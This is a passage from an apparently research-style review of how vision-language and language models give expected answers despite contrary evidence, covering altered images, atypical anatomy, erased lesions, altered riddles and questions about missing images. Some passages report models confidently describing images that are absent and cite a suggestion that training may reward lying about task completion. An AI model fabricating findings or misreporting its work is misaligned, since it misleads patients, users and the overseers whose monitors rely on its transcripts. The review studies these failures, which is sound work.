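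For the brain scans, which come from real patients, the researchers replaced the tumour region of one type of MRI scan with the same region from another type, then tested whether models noticed that the tumour no longer matched its surroundings. Accuracy fell from 53 per cent on the original scans to 35 per cent on the altered ones. A model that struggles with the originals may not know what each type of scan looks like, so this drop is weaker evidence than the others that models report what they expect.

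### How people do on the same pictures

Vo and colleagues showed 78 people five altered and five ordinary animals each. People who saw each picture for a fifth of a second counted the legs correctly on half of the altered animals and gave the usual number on 34 per cent. People who had two seconds were right on 94 per cent and gave the usual number on 5 per cent. People therefore make the same error as the models when they see a picture only briefly, much as they did with Bruner and Postman's playing cards. But even those who had only a fifth of a second made it far less often than the models.

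In the CounterCount study, people scored 98.9 per cent on ordinary pictures and 97.5 per cent on altered ones. These figures overstate how well one person would do, because each answer is the majority vote of 25 people. The researchers also admitted only people who did well on an entry test of ten pictures, six of them altered. One showed a cat with three legs, and the right answer was "three". Participants therefore knew to expect unusual counts and not to count a missing leg.

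The models had no such preparation, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair but cannot account for most of the gap. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images had unrealistic counts, accuracy on altered images rose only to 53.8 per cent.

### Are the tests fair to the models?

Nearly all of these pictures are artificial, and a model might fail on them because they look odd for reasons unrelated to the number of legs. CounterCount largely answers this objection. Its ordinary pictures came from the same generator as its altered ones, and the models answered correctly on more than nine in ten of the ordinary pictures. Editing could still leave traces that confuse a model. But Vo and colleagues drew their flags and game boards with code, which leaves no such traces, and models gave the expected answer about as often on these as on the generated animals. Coming from the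 same company as the image generator did not help a model either. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the usual number of legs for every altered animal, although another Google model had drawn them.

These results don't establish how models handle anomalies that occur naturally. PriVE-Bench includes ordinary photographs from the web, but its anomalies come from editing. Alzahrani and colleagues point out that it would be extremely difficult to find natural photographs that differ only in the number of one part.

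The objection that the edits are too small is stronger. Vo and colleagues tested it by varying the size of the images, and average accuracy rose only from 15 per cent at 384 pixels to 18 per cent at 1,152. This test is weak, because enlarging a whole photograph doesn't increase the share of it that a car badge takes up. The models got 0.4 per cent of the altered car badges right and 18 per cent of the altered shoe logos, which fill more of the picture. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a finer view of the image also corrected the answer about the five-legged wolf. So some of the errors in VLMBias probably come from details that the models saw poorly. The objection applies less to CounterCount, where accuracy still fell by almost half even though the edits are often large and were all checked to be plainly visible.

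Models also struggle to count when nothing misleads them. The best control for this would be to have them count the same number of parts on an unfamiliar object with no usual number, but neither VLMBias nor CounterCount reports one. Vo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models scored 100 per cent on original pictures and 25 per cent on altered ones. But the right answer was always yes for the originals and no for the altered pictures, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100 per cent and zero. Alzahrani and colleagues instead rely on small numbers, which should be the easiest to count, though they cite studies in which some models miscount those too.

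CounterCount's four answer options allow a rough estimate of how many of these errors are due to weak counting. On altered pictures, models chose the usual count in 39 per cent of answers and the other two wrong numbers in 11.4 per cent, or about 6 per cent each. If miscounting led models to the usual count just as often, it would explain about 6 of the 39 percentage points, and expectation would explain the other 33. The share due to expectation could be smaller, because a model that tends to count too low will choose the usual count more often when the edit has added a part.

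## Does the error persist with real medical images?

The objection that the test pictures are artificial does not apply to medical images of people born with unusual anatomy. An X-ray of a six-fingered hand contradicts the familiar fact that hands have five fingers, but it is unedited and taken with the same equipment as any other hand X-ray.

Polydactyly, or having extra fingers or toes, occurs in 0.37 to 1.2 per 1,000 live births, according to *A review of polydactyly and its inheritance* (Bubshait, 2022). One person in 400 to 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys join before birth, usually at their lower ends, according to *Clinical Implications of Prenatal Ultrasonographic Detection of Horseshoe Kidney*. About one person in 10,000 has situs inversus, in which the organs of the chest and abdomen are a mirror image of the usual arrangement. *Left-Sided Abdominal Pain Revealing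 Acute Cholecystitis in Situs Inversus Totalis* describes a 65-year-old woman with the condition whose inflamed gallbladder hurt on the left. Doctors expect that pain on the right, so they may misdiagnose such a patient or operate late.

These variants are rare, but not nearly as rare as the five-legged dog, whose odds were assumed earlier to be 1 to 100,000. The evidence from a scan has to favour a horseshoe kidney by only a little more than 500 to 1 to make it the better answer. A scan that clearly shows the join should easily provide that much evidence.

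### Testing models on unusual anatomy

For *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues collected 100 images of atypical anatomy and matched them with 100 typical ones. They called the collection AdversarialAnatomyBench, after an earlier set of "natural adversarial examples", unedited photographs that are easy for people but hard for models. The images cover 20 parts of the body and seven imaging types: X-ray, CT, MRI, MRI of blood vessels, ultrasound, fluoroscopy (live X-ray) and ordinary photography. The researchers removed markings that could reveal the answer.

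They wrote 34 questions, such as which side of the body the tip of the heart is on, and put each to both typical and atypical images. The right answer for an atypical image always differs from the usual one. On average, the 25 models tested were right on 71 per cent of the typical images and 28 per cent of the atypical ones. Three medical students with little experience of radiology answered the same questions. The table gives their average and the results for six of the models:

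| | Typical: correct (%) | Atypical: correct (%) | Atypical: expected answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2 | 83.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 79.9 | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1 | 26.0 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9 | 25.0 | 71.0 |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 37.0 | 41.2 |

Of the models, GPT-5 scored highest on atypical anatomy, but its score was barely half that of the students. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on typical anatomy, almost level with the students, but got only a quarter of the atypical images right. When it got these wrong, it nearly always gave the expected answer. MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained on medical material, did far better than Gemma on typical anatomy and slightly worse on atypical anatomy. The medical training apparently taught it more about what bodies usually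 look like than about how to check what an image shows.

The bias rates are harder to interpret for questions with only two possible answers, such as left or right, because every wrong answer is also the expected one. Counting questions, which cover 61 of the 100 atypical images, avoid this problem. Models answered "five" 74 per cent of the time when shown a hand or foot with extra digits. When shown a doubled ureter, the tube that drains a kidney, they answered "two", the usual total, 84 per cent of the time.

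For a fused kidney, the models answered "two" in 96 per cent of cases. This is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because a horseshoe kidney forms from two kidneys, and someone who saw the join might still count two. There is no similar justification for answering "five" when a hand has six fingers.

The typical and atypical images in each pair show different patients, so they differ in more ways than the pairs in CounterCount, where only the number of one part changes. Mayer and colleagues checked whether the atypical images were simply of lower quality. Standard measures of image quality were similar for both groups, and the gap remained when the researchers blurred and degraded every image in the same way. It also remained when they warned the models that the image might show a rare case.

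The collection is small, and 15 of the 34 questions have only one atypical image, so GPT-5's score of zero on 16 of the variants is often based on a single image. Lung images make up 16 of the 100 atypical cases. If every variant counts equally, GPT-5's gap between typical and atypical anatomy widens from 36 to 46 percentage points.

All the images come from public sources, so some models may have been trained on them. That should have raised their scores, if it had any effect. The models also received only one slice of each CT or MRI scan, whereas a radiologist would scroll through all of them. But a medical student helped choose slices that were enough to answer the question, and the students in the comparison saw the same ones, so the missing slices can't explain why the models did so much worse than the students.

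### Is anything atypical in this image?

A question about the number of kidneys directs the model to the feature that matters. Mayer and colleagues also asked ten of the models, without directing them to that feature, whether they could see anything atypical in each image and, if so, what it was.

Nine of the ten models flagged at least 82 of the 100 atypical images, and two flagged all of them. But most of the models also flagged most of the typical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave the best explanations, flagged 99 atypical images. It identified the relevant variant in 34.1 per cent of them and cited something else in the rest.

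Some of those alarms may have been justified. Mayer and colleagues chose the typical images because they were normal in the feature the original question asked about, but a scan with two normal kidneys may still show an unrelated disease. They often had no other information about the patient. They also had GPT-5, one of the ten models tested, grade the explanations.

Even so, the flags carry little information. A model that flags nearly everything will catch nearly every anomaly and tell its user almost nothing.

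When someone asks whether a medical image shows anything atypical, the expected answer is probably yes. Similarly, when Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro about missing images, it mostly reported disease.

### Questions about treatment

For the second follow-up test, Mayer and colleagues wrote questions about what should be done for the patient in 70 of the images. Each question had two options, and the right choice depended on recognising the anatomy. One question, about an ultrasound of a pregnancy, said that one team had been called to resuscitate the newborn and asked whether the delivery needed more teams. The answer depends on how many babies the image shows. Another question, about an image of a fetus, offered a choice between a routine scan later in the pregnancy and a referral for genetic counselling. A missing nasal bone, which can indicate a genetic disorder, would call for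 the referral.

On these questions the pattern reversed. GPT-5 was right on 88.6 per cent of the atypical cases and 22.9 per cent of the typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0 and 42.9 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick 77.1 and 20.0 per cent.

The models tended to choose the more cautious option, which is right when the anatomy is atypical and wrong when it is typical. They had not become better at seeing unusual anatomy. In several cases, their written reasoning justified the choice with findings that were not in the image. Averaged over both kinds of image, the three models scored 56, 61 and 49 per cent, while a model that always chose the cautious option would have scored 50.

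A test with only atypical images would have made GPT-5 look nearly reliable here. The wording of the question changed which answer the models favoured, and this changed their score on those images.

These results are preliminary. The study used only 35 images of each kind, and the scores probably depend heavily on how the options were worded. The researchers had to discard many realistic questions, such as whether someone with a single kidney could safely donate it, because the answers depend on much more than a scan. The study did not measure harm to patients, and Mayer and colleagues say they have not shown that models perform worse on clinically relevant tasks when a patient's anatomy is unusual.

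### Newer models and vanished lesions

The models in that study date mostly from 2025. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. They edited images rather than looking for rare anatomy. They took 219 scans and other images that showed a lesion, erased it, and filled the gap to match the tissue around it. They asked the models whether the image showed, for example, a polyp. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion in place.

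The models were right on 83 to 89 per cent of the images that contained the lesion. When the researchers removed the lesion, the models still reported it on 41 to 62 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon did best. The wording of the question cannot have been the only cause, because no model reported a lesion when shown a plain grey rectangle instead, and all asked for a better image.

The erasure may have left traces of disease. Two specialists read 36 of the erased images without knowing which had been edited, and they still saw the lesion in 16. On the 20 they judged clear, the nine models together reported the lesion 43 per cent of the time. This is the more trustworthy figure, but it is uncertain because it rests on only 20 images (95 per cent interval 32 to 56).

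Gurram and colleagues also tested three of the models on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos. Both frames in a pair came from the same video, but only one showed a polyp. On the polyp-free frames, the models said there was no polyp or declined to decide 68 to 79 per cent of the time, so they wrongly reported a polyp at most 32 per cent of the time. Across all nine models, the rate was 45 per cent on images from which a polyp had been erased. Current models therefore also report absent findings on real images, but the erased images probably exaggerate how often.

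In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) swapped one patient's chest X-ray for another's instead of editing the images. The question stayed the same, but if the first X-ray showed a collapsed lung, for example, the second did not. A model that had answered correctly for the first X-ray should therefore change its answer for the second. Three open models that clearly used the image failed to change their answer in 46 to 52 per cent of cases. A fourth, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question.

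Most of the failures by the three open models could come from difficulty in reading chest X-rays rather than from expectation. The study also tested a simple classifier that works from the image alone and has no language model, and it too failed to change its answer in about 40 per cent of cases.

In the same study, a medical language model that received no image scored 91.8 per cent on 452 questions where the finding was always present, higher than every model that used the X-rays. A good score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray. On a balanced set of 200 cases, where guessing without the image does not help, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent, while the systems scored between 50 and 73 per cent.

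### Left, right and mirrored organs

A person's liver is nearly always on the right, so a model can answer many questions about the position of organs without using the image. *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) removed this shortcut by rotating and flipping CT slices of the abdomen. The study asked four older models questions such as "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?" and told them to answer from the image. All four scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

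GPT-4o's answers about left and right agreed with the image 50.6 per cent of the time and with standard anatomy 75.7 per cent of the time. This result is not conclusive, because doctors use "left" and "right" for the patient's sides, and the model may have done the same despite its instructions. A second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers put a letter on each organ and asked about the organs by name and letter, and GPT-4o was right about 60 per cent of the time. When they dropped the names and asked only about the positions of the letters, such as whether one was below the other, it scored over 85 per cent on the same kind of image. GPT-4o could locate the letters, but the organ names biased its answers towards standard anatomy.

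Pixtral, an open model, showed the same pattern more weakly. The other two models did poorly even when they only had to compare markers on a blank white background, so we can learn little about the effect of expectation from their errors on the scans.

The damage done by naming the organs raises the question of whether the expectation comes from language. *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS* (Rassekh, 2026) tested two systems that have no language component. Both mark which parts of a CT scan belong to which organ. Rassekh mirrored each scan left to right, ran the system on it, flipped the result back and measured how well it overlapped with the result for the original scan. An overlap of 1 means the results agree completely, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

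The average overlap was close to 0 in both systems for the spleen, the gallbladder and the large vein that carries blood up from the legs, and between 0.33 and 0.40 for the liver. In one scan that Rassekh reproduces, both systems labelled the liver as the spleen and the spleen as the liver, the same kind of error as answering "four" for a five-legged dog. TotalSegmentator did well on the heart and the spinal cord, which lie near the middle of the body. Neither system gave any warning that something was wrong.

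(Both systems also called whichever kidney was on the left the left kidney. That is not a mistake, since a person with mirrored organs still has a left kidney on the left. But it shows that the systems were going by position.)

The likely cause is that the developers left mirrored images out of the training data for both systems. Developers often add mirrored copies to make a system more robust, but these developers did not because a mirrored left kidney looks like a right one. The training data is therefore unlikely to have included many livers on the left. CADS had about 18 times as much training data as TotalSegmentator and did no better, so more ordinary scans evidently do not help. Nobody has yet retrained either system with mirrored scans and corrected labels to confirm the explanation.

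Rassekh's test measures whether a system's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct. A flipped scan only approximates a patient with situs inversus, who may have other abnormalities, and all 180 scans came from a single institution. Still, the overlap was zero in many scans, which leaves little doubt that a system with no language can depend on where an organ usually is.

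### Age and injury as sources of expectation

Medical images usually come with information about the patient, which can also create an expectation. In *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model*, Shi and Tong (2026) gave an open model, Qwen3-VL, images from 42 patients with bone tumours or similar growths, along with each patient's age, sex and a brief history. Some of its errors resemble the anchoring that radiologists describe.

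An MRI of a 15-year-old boy who had injured his thigh the day before showed a cancerous mass almost 13 centimetres long. When the researchers told the model to act as a radiologist, it diagnosed a fracture, and in one version of the test it explained the mass as swelling and bleeding. When they told it to act as a bone cancer specialist, it included a tumour among the possible diagnoses. In another case, a 42-year-old man had osteosarcoma, a bone cancer best known in teenagers. In the specialist role, the model described the bone destruction correctly but ranked osteosarcoma third, calling it less likely because of his age.

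These cases illustrate the error but can't show how common it is, because Shi and Tong tested one model and picked out its severe mistakes. They used phone photos of scans on a computer screen, to imitate how rural clinics send them, and did not test clean copies. The model may therefore have relied on what it expected because the images were poor. Its first diagnosis was right for at most 12 of the 42 patients.

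The way the researchers chose patients also partly explains one group of errors. In middle-aged people with harmless growths, the model repeatedly diagnosed cancer that had spread from elsewhere. One was a 47-year-old woman with a simple cyst, whose smooth, regular edges in the images should have counted against that diagnosis. Cancer that has spread to the bone is common, so the model's guess would often be right in a hospital. It could never be right in this test because the researchers had left out every patient with such cancer.

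## Does it also happen with written text, and when the input is missing?

The monitors inside AI companies read transcripts, so results on images of dogs and kidneys matter for them only if models make the same error with text. Errors with text are also harder to blame on unclear input, because a typed word is normally legible, whereas a leg in a photograph can be blurred or hidden behind another. Transcription falls somewhere between image and text tasks, because the model receives a picture of a page and must write down its words.

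### Copying misspelled words

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested whether models copy misspellings or correct them. They took ordinary web text in English, Chinese and Korean, damaged some of the words and turned each text into a clean image of a single page, making 1,455 pages in all. In English, they shuffled a word's inner letters ("standard" became "sdanartd"), swapped letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord") or replaced them with random letters ("xkpmewqi"). The changes affected about 5 per cent of the characters on a page. Every letter remained legible, and the researchers knew what a faithful copy should contain.

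They gave the pages to 15 systems: eight general vision-language models, five models specialised in reading documents, and two traditional character-recognition programs, Tesseract and docTR. They scored each system by its word error rate, which is the number of words it got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words on the page. For Chinese, they counted characters instead. They then compared the rate on damaged pages with the rate on undamaged ones.

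In English, damage raised the error rate by up to 6.9 percentage points for the general models, by 0.1 to 3.4 points for the specialised models and by less than 0.8 points for the traditional programs. Tesseract was less robust in Korean, where it lost up to 3.6 points, but it already got 40 per cent of the words wrong on undamaged Korean pages. The table shows English results for shuffled words:

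| System | Type | Rise in word error rate (points) | Shuffled words copied wrongly (%) | Share of those errors that restored the original word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Traditional | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 1.9 | 3.4 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 2.3 | 3.0 | 27 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Specialised | 3.4 | 4.8 | 59 |
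| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 6.9 | 10.4 | 46 |

The last column is a share of errors, so multiplying it by the column before it gives something closer to a bias rate across all shuffled words. InternVL3.5-4B restored the original spelling of about 5 per cent of the shuffled words, and olmOCR-2-7B of about 3 per cent. Even these models copied most shuffled words letter for letter, whereas models in VLMBias gave the usual number of legs for 94 per cent of the altered animals. One likely reason is that models read much better than they count. Seven of the eight general models got fewer than 1.5 per cent of words wrong on undamaged English pages.

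Rewriting also explains little of the 6.9-point loss. About 7 per cent of the words on these pages were shuffled, so restoring 5 per cent of them adds only about 0.35 points to the error rate. Most of InternVL's additional errors were on correctly spelled words, so restoring the expected spelling can't explain them. It got 7.9 per cent of these words wrong on pages with shuffled words, compared with 1.3 per cent of all words on undamaged pages. Lee and colleagues suspect that these errors and the rewriting have a common cause.

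To isolate the rewriting, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they altered and highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages, then asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9 per cent of cases when the letters were shuffled and in 6.0 per cent when they were replaced with similar-looking ones, but never when they were random. A shuffled word such as "sdanartd" still suggests "standard", whereas a random string such as "xkpmewqi" gives the model no word to expect. The model restored up to 10 per cent of short shuffled words, but none with eight letters or more. Of the 20 shuffled words it restored, 19 were among the quarter whose internal representations in the model differed least from those of the original words.

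Lee and colleagues conclude that a stronger language prior produces more rewriting, but two results count against this. Gemini-3-Flash is a capable language model, yet none of its errors on shuffled words restored the original. Across several sizes of two model families, the larger models were not consistently more affected. A strong prior may be necessary for rewriting, but it does not seem to be sufficient.

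The test may also be a little unfair, because the prompt asked the models only to extract all the text, and many users would be glad to have typing errors corrected. When Lee and colleagues told two of the models to copy everything exactly, the losses shrank by 30 to 50 per cent.

### Names and misspellings in an archive

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) asked for exact copies from the start, at least from the models that accept free-form instructions. They used 175 scanned pages from an archive of Uruguay's 1973–1985 military dictatorship. The archive, which human rights investigators use as evidence, consists mostly of typewritten reports. The prompt included instructions to preserve the spelling, not to invent missing text and to mark anything unreadable as illegible.

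The models still corrected some misspellings, but not consistently. In its reasoning mode, Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but copied "permamentes", a misspelling of "permanentes", unchanged. The traditional program docTR did not correct spelling, though it sometimes misread letters.

By the usual measures, the vision-language models did better than the traditional programs. On the median page, Qwen 3.6 got 1.7 per cent of the characters wrong and docTR 5.7 per cent. (Qwen 3.6's average was slightly worse, at 11.2 per cent against 10.2, because it occasionally failed badly.) But some of the models' errors changed the facts, by replacing the names of people and countries with other names, usually where the print was clear, or by adding people to lists of names. A wrong surname barely affects the score because it changes only a few characters.

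Gardella and colleagues attribute the substituted names to the models having learned which names are likely. That is plausible, but they did not test whether the substitutes were more common than the names they replaced. They also present selected examples without counting the errors, so the study shows that these errors occur but not how often.

One scan included an area with no recoverable text. Most of the models whose output the researchers show for this area made up plausible words instead of marking it as illegible, and the words differed between models.

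### Familiar puzzles with a different answer

Both transcription studies gave the model the text as an image. Puzzles typed directly into a prompt are closer in this respect to the transcripts that monitors read.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

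Nine models answered each version ten times. On average, they were right on 84.9 per cent of the original riddles and 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. The 100 adults who took part did the reverse, with 50.5 per cent on the originals and 80.5 per cent on the altered versions. The newest models from the three largest companies in the test differed widely:

| | Original riddles: correct (%) | Altered riddles: correct (%) |
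|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 86 |

All three companies have released newer models since.

To test whether memory caused the errors, the researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to answer the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. This is good evidence that the errors come from having learned the riddle, because a model that was merely bad at puzzles would do worse on both versions. But a model that has learned a riddle can still avoid the error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost verbatim, and Gemini still noticed most of the changes.

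In 90.8 per cent of their errors on altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. That figure includes any far-fetched explanation, not only the answer to the original riddle, so it is not a bias rate. Many of the altered riddles also end by asking how the situation is possible, which suggests that something needs explaining. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that expecting a trick could be a rational inference, since most texts that look like riddles contain one. Under Bayes' rule, though, that expectation should decide the answer only where the text leaves it open, and a text in which the cowboy leaves on Monday doesn't leave it open. The scoring was also lenient, since a model could claim that the horse was called Sunday and still get the point if it answered that the cowboy left on a Monday.

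The comparison with people is limited because most participants had no remembered solution to mislead them. The researchers discarded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, and this affected only 8 of 600 answers. The human scores are therefore weak evidence of how people who knew the riddles would do.

### Does reasoning prevent it?

None of the nine models used its extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. More time to reason might have helped. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on well-known probability puzzles and modified versions of them, and the models without active reasoning, such as GLM 5 and Grok 4, did worst. These models differ from the others in more than reasoning, so the comparison is only weak evidence that reasoning helps.

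One of the puzzles was the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. In the modified version the contestant should not switch, but several models recommended switching.

A model can also reach the right answer in its written reasoning and then abandon it. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites maths problems so that they ask for a different quantity, and models sometimes give the answer to the original problem instead. In one example, a model correctly calculated −1, objected that a number of feet can't be negative, then wrote that 100 minus 1 is 20 and gave 20, the original answer. The objection was reasonable, but it does not explain why the model chose 20. Models gave original answers less often on newer sets of problems, which they are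 less likely to have seen in training.

Other collections of altered puzzles report the same kind of failure, including *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which has 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The failure rates depend on how the researchers chose the puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) instructed its puzzle writers to check that large models got an altered puzzle wrong, and to try another change if the models got it right. One example is a simplified version of a puzzle about people opening and closing a row of 100 lockers. Gemini answered 10, which is the answer to the original puzzle. A collection built this way can prove that the error exists, but it will exaggerate how common the error is.

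### Patients with one decisive detail changed

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, made a similar change to descriptions of patients. They took cases from an existing collection in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable, and rewrote each as a patient's own account. They then replaced the details that pointed to the correct diagnosis with details that pointed to its rival, and left the rest alone. This produced 5,383 pairs of original and altered accounts, covering 49 diseases. Four doctors checked 1,500 pairs and approved 96 per cent of them.

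The most important figure is how often a model that had diagnosed the original correctly gave the same diagnosis after the change:

| | Original correct (%) | Both versions correct (%) | Old diagnosis kept, where the original was correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 43.0 |

Of the cases GPT-5 had first diagnosed correctly, it switched to the right new diagnosis in only 29 per cent and chose a third disease in 19 per cent. In over a third of its errors, its reasoning left out the decisive symptom. In the others, its reasoning included the symptom but did not draw the right conclusion from it.

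A learned expectation is less clearly the cause of these errors than of the riddle errors. Most of the patient's account still fits the old diagnosis, so a model could keep that diagnosis just by giving the decisive detail too little weight. The old diagnosis was also not the more probable one to begin with, because the researchers had chosen cases where two diagnoses were nearly tied. The best evidence for expectation is that errors were especially frequent with diseases such as pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with those of much more common conditions such as anxiety and flu.

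The models were apparently better at judging a diagnosis than at reaching one. An altered case stayed in the collection only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) agreed that it pointed to the new diagnosis. Yet GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed when they had to diagnose these patients themselves.

### Questions about images that are not there

In all of these tests, the input contained evidence against the expected answer. When the input is missing, there is no evidence either way, and the system should say that the input is missing.

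Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from X-rays to licence plates and circuit diagrams, and sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without attaching any images or mentioning that they were missing. They counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty, and used GPT-5 as the judge. On average, the models gave confident descriptions more than 60 per cent of the time. The rate rose to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models when the researchers added a common instruction that presupposes an image, telling the models to rely on the visual evidence.

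Different models often invented different things, because the expected answer depends on the model when a question leaves the answer open. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail.

When a question names something to look for, models tend to report it. Gemini-2.5-Pro described small haemorrhages and fatty deposits when asked to examine a photograph of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. Gemini-3-Pro reported a large recent stroke when asked to check a brain scan for one.

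When asked to diagnose missing images, Gemini-3-Pro tended to report disease, which fits this pattern. In 200 attempts at each of five kinds of medical image, "Normal" was among its most frequent single answers, but diseases together outnumbered it. Most moles are harmless, so a model that reported what is most common would have answered that a mole was harmless. Asadi and colleagues measured this tendency only in Gemini-3-Pro, and it does not appear with every model and question. When asked whether a missing chest X-ray showed any abnormal findings, GPT-5 wrote a report describing healthy lungs.

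OpenAI had run a similar test in 2025. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, it removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also among the models that Asadi and colleagues tested a few months later, with a much higher average of over 60 per cent. The two tests used different questions and prompts, and adding one sentence to the prompt raised the rates in *Mirage* considerably, so a low rate on charts doesn't guarantee a low rate on X-rays.

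The cause of these confident answers is not established. OpenAI suggests that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task, or to sound surer than they are, because training rewards it. If so, some mirages are closer to deception than to reporting what the model expects, and we can't distinguish the two by counting confident answers.

### High scores without the images

A mirage can also contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks with and without their images, and calculated a mirage score:

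mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the images, and medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer this way. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5 per cent of the questions correctly with the images and 44 per cent without them. It therefore kept about 71 per cent of its accuracy, which is its mirage score. Lucky guesses explain some of this, since the questions offer up to five options and random guessing would get about 20 per cent right, but they can't explain the rest. The models also described the missing images in support of their answers, as fluently as they described real ones.

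The researchers also trained a small language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, still without images, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10 per cent higher than radiologists. It had learned patterns in the questions and answers, so this is a finding about the benchmark more than about medicine.

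A further analysis by Asadi and colleagues comes closer to measuring how often an image changes a model's answer. They removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro or Gemini-3-Pro had answered correctly without the image, leaving only questions that all three had got wrong from the text alone. When given the images, GPT-5.1 answered 67 per cent of the remaining questions correctly on MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, 41 per cent on a medical benchmark and 15 per cent on MicroVQA, which uses microscope images. The low MicroVQA figure does not necessarily mean that the model's expectations overrode the image, because the remaining questions are probably harder than average and microscope images may be hard for the model to interpret.

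The researchers also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess. Its scores fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues think that a model answering as if the image were there uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. They may be right, but they tested only one model, and they also asked it to write down its reason when guessing, so the prompts differed in more than one way. Either way, a developer who asks a model to guess in order to find out which questions need an image will overestimate how many do.

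## Why does the learned expectation win over the evidence?

When a model answers that a five-legged dog has four legs, it could have lost the evidence for the fifth leg at several points. Most vision-language models whose internals researchers can study work roughly the same way. Software resizes the picture to a size the model accepts and divides it into small squares called patches. A vision encoder, a network trained on images, turns each patch into a list of numbers representing its content. A small connecting network converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same format as the tokens for words. The language model then processes the image tokens and the question together in several dozen layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one position in the sequence to another, and blocks called MLPs transform the information at each position. At the last position,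 the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next word, and it usually outputs the word with the highest score.

A detail can disappear before the encoder receives it. Vankadaru and DuTell found that blurring a full-size photograph had almost no effect on three of the models they tested. These models shrink every image to 336 or 224 pixels, which removes most of the difference between a sharp photograph and a slightly blurred one. When they blurred the images after shrinking them, the models followed the image less often. Shrinking that hides a slight blur will also hide a small detail, such as a fifth ring on a distant car badge.

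### Does the encoder register the unusual detail?

Vo and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from a network's internal numbers. They used LLaVA-OneVision, an open model that combines an encoder called SigLIP with a very small language model. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, ran them through the encoder alone, averaged its output across image patches and trained the probe on most of the results. On 696 new pictures, the probe distinguished four legs from five 95.26 per cent of the time. The complete model was right 49.71 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43 per cent of the pictures.

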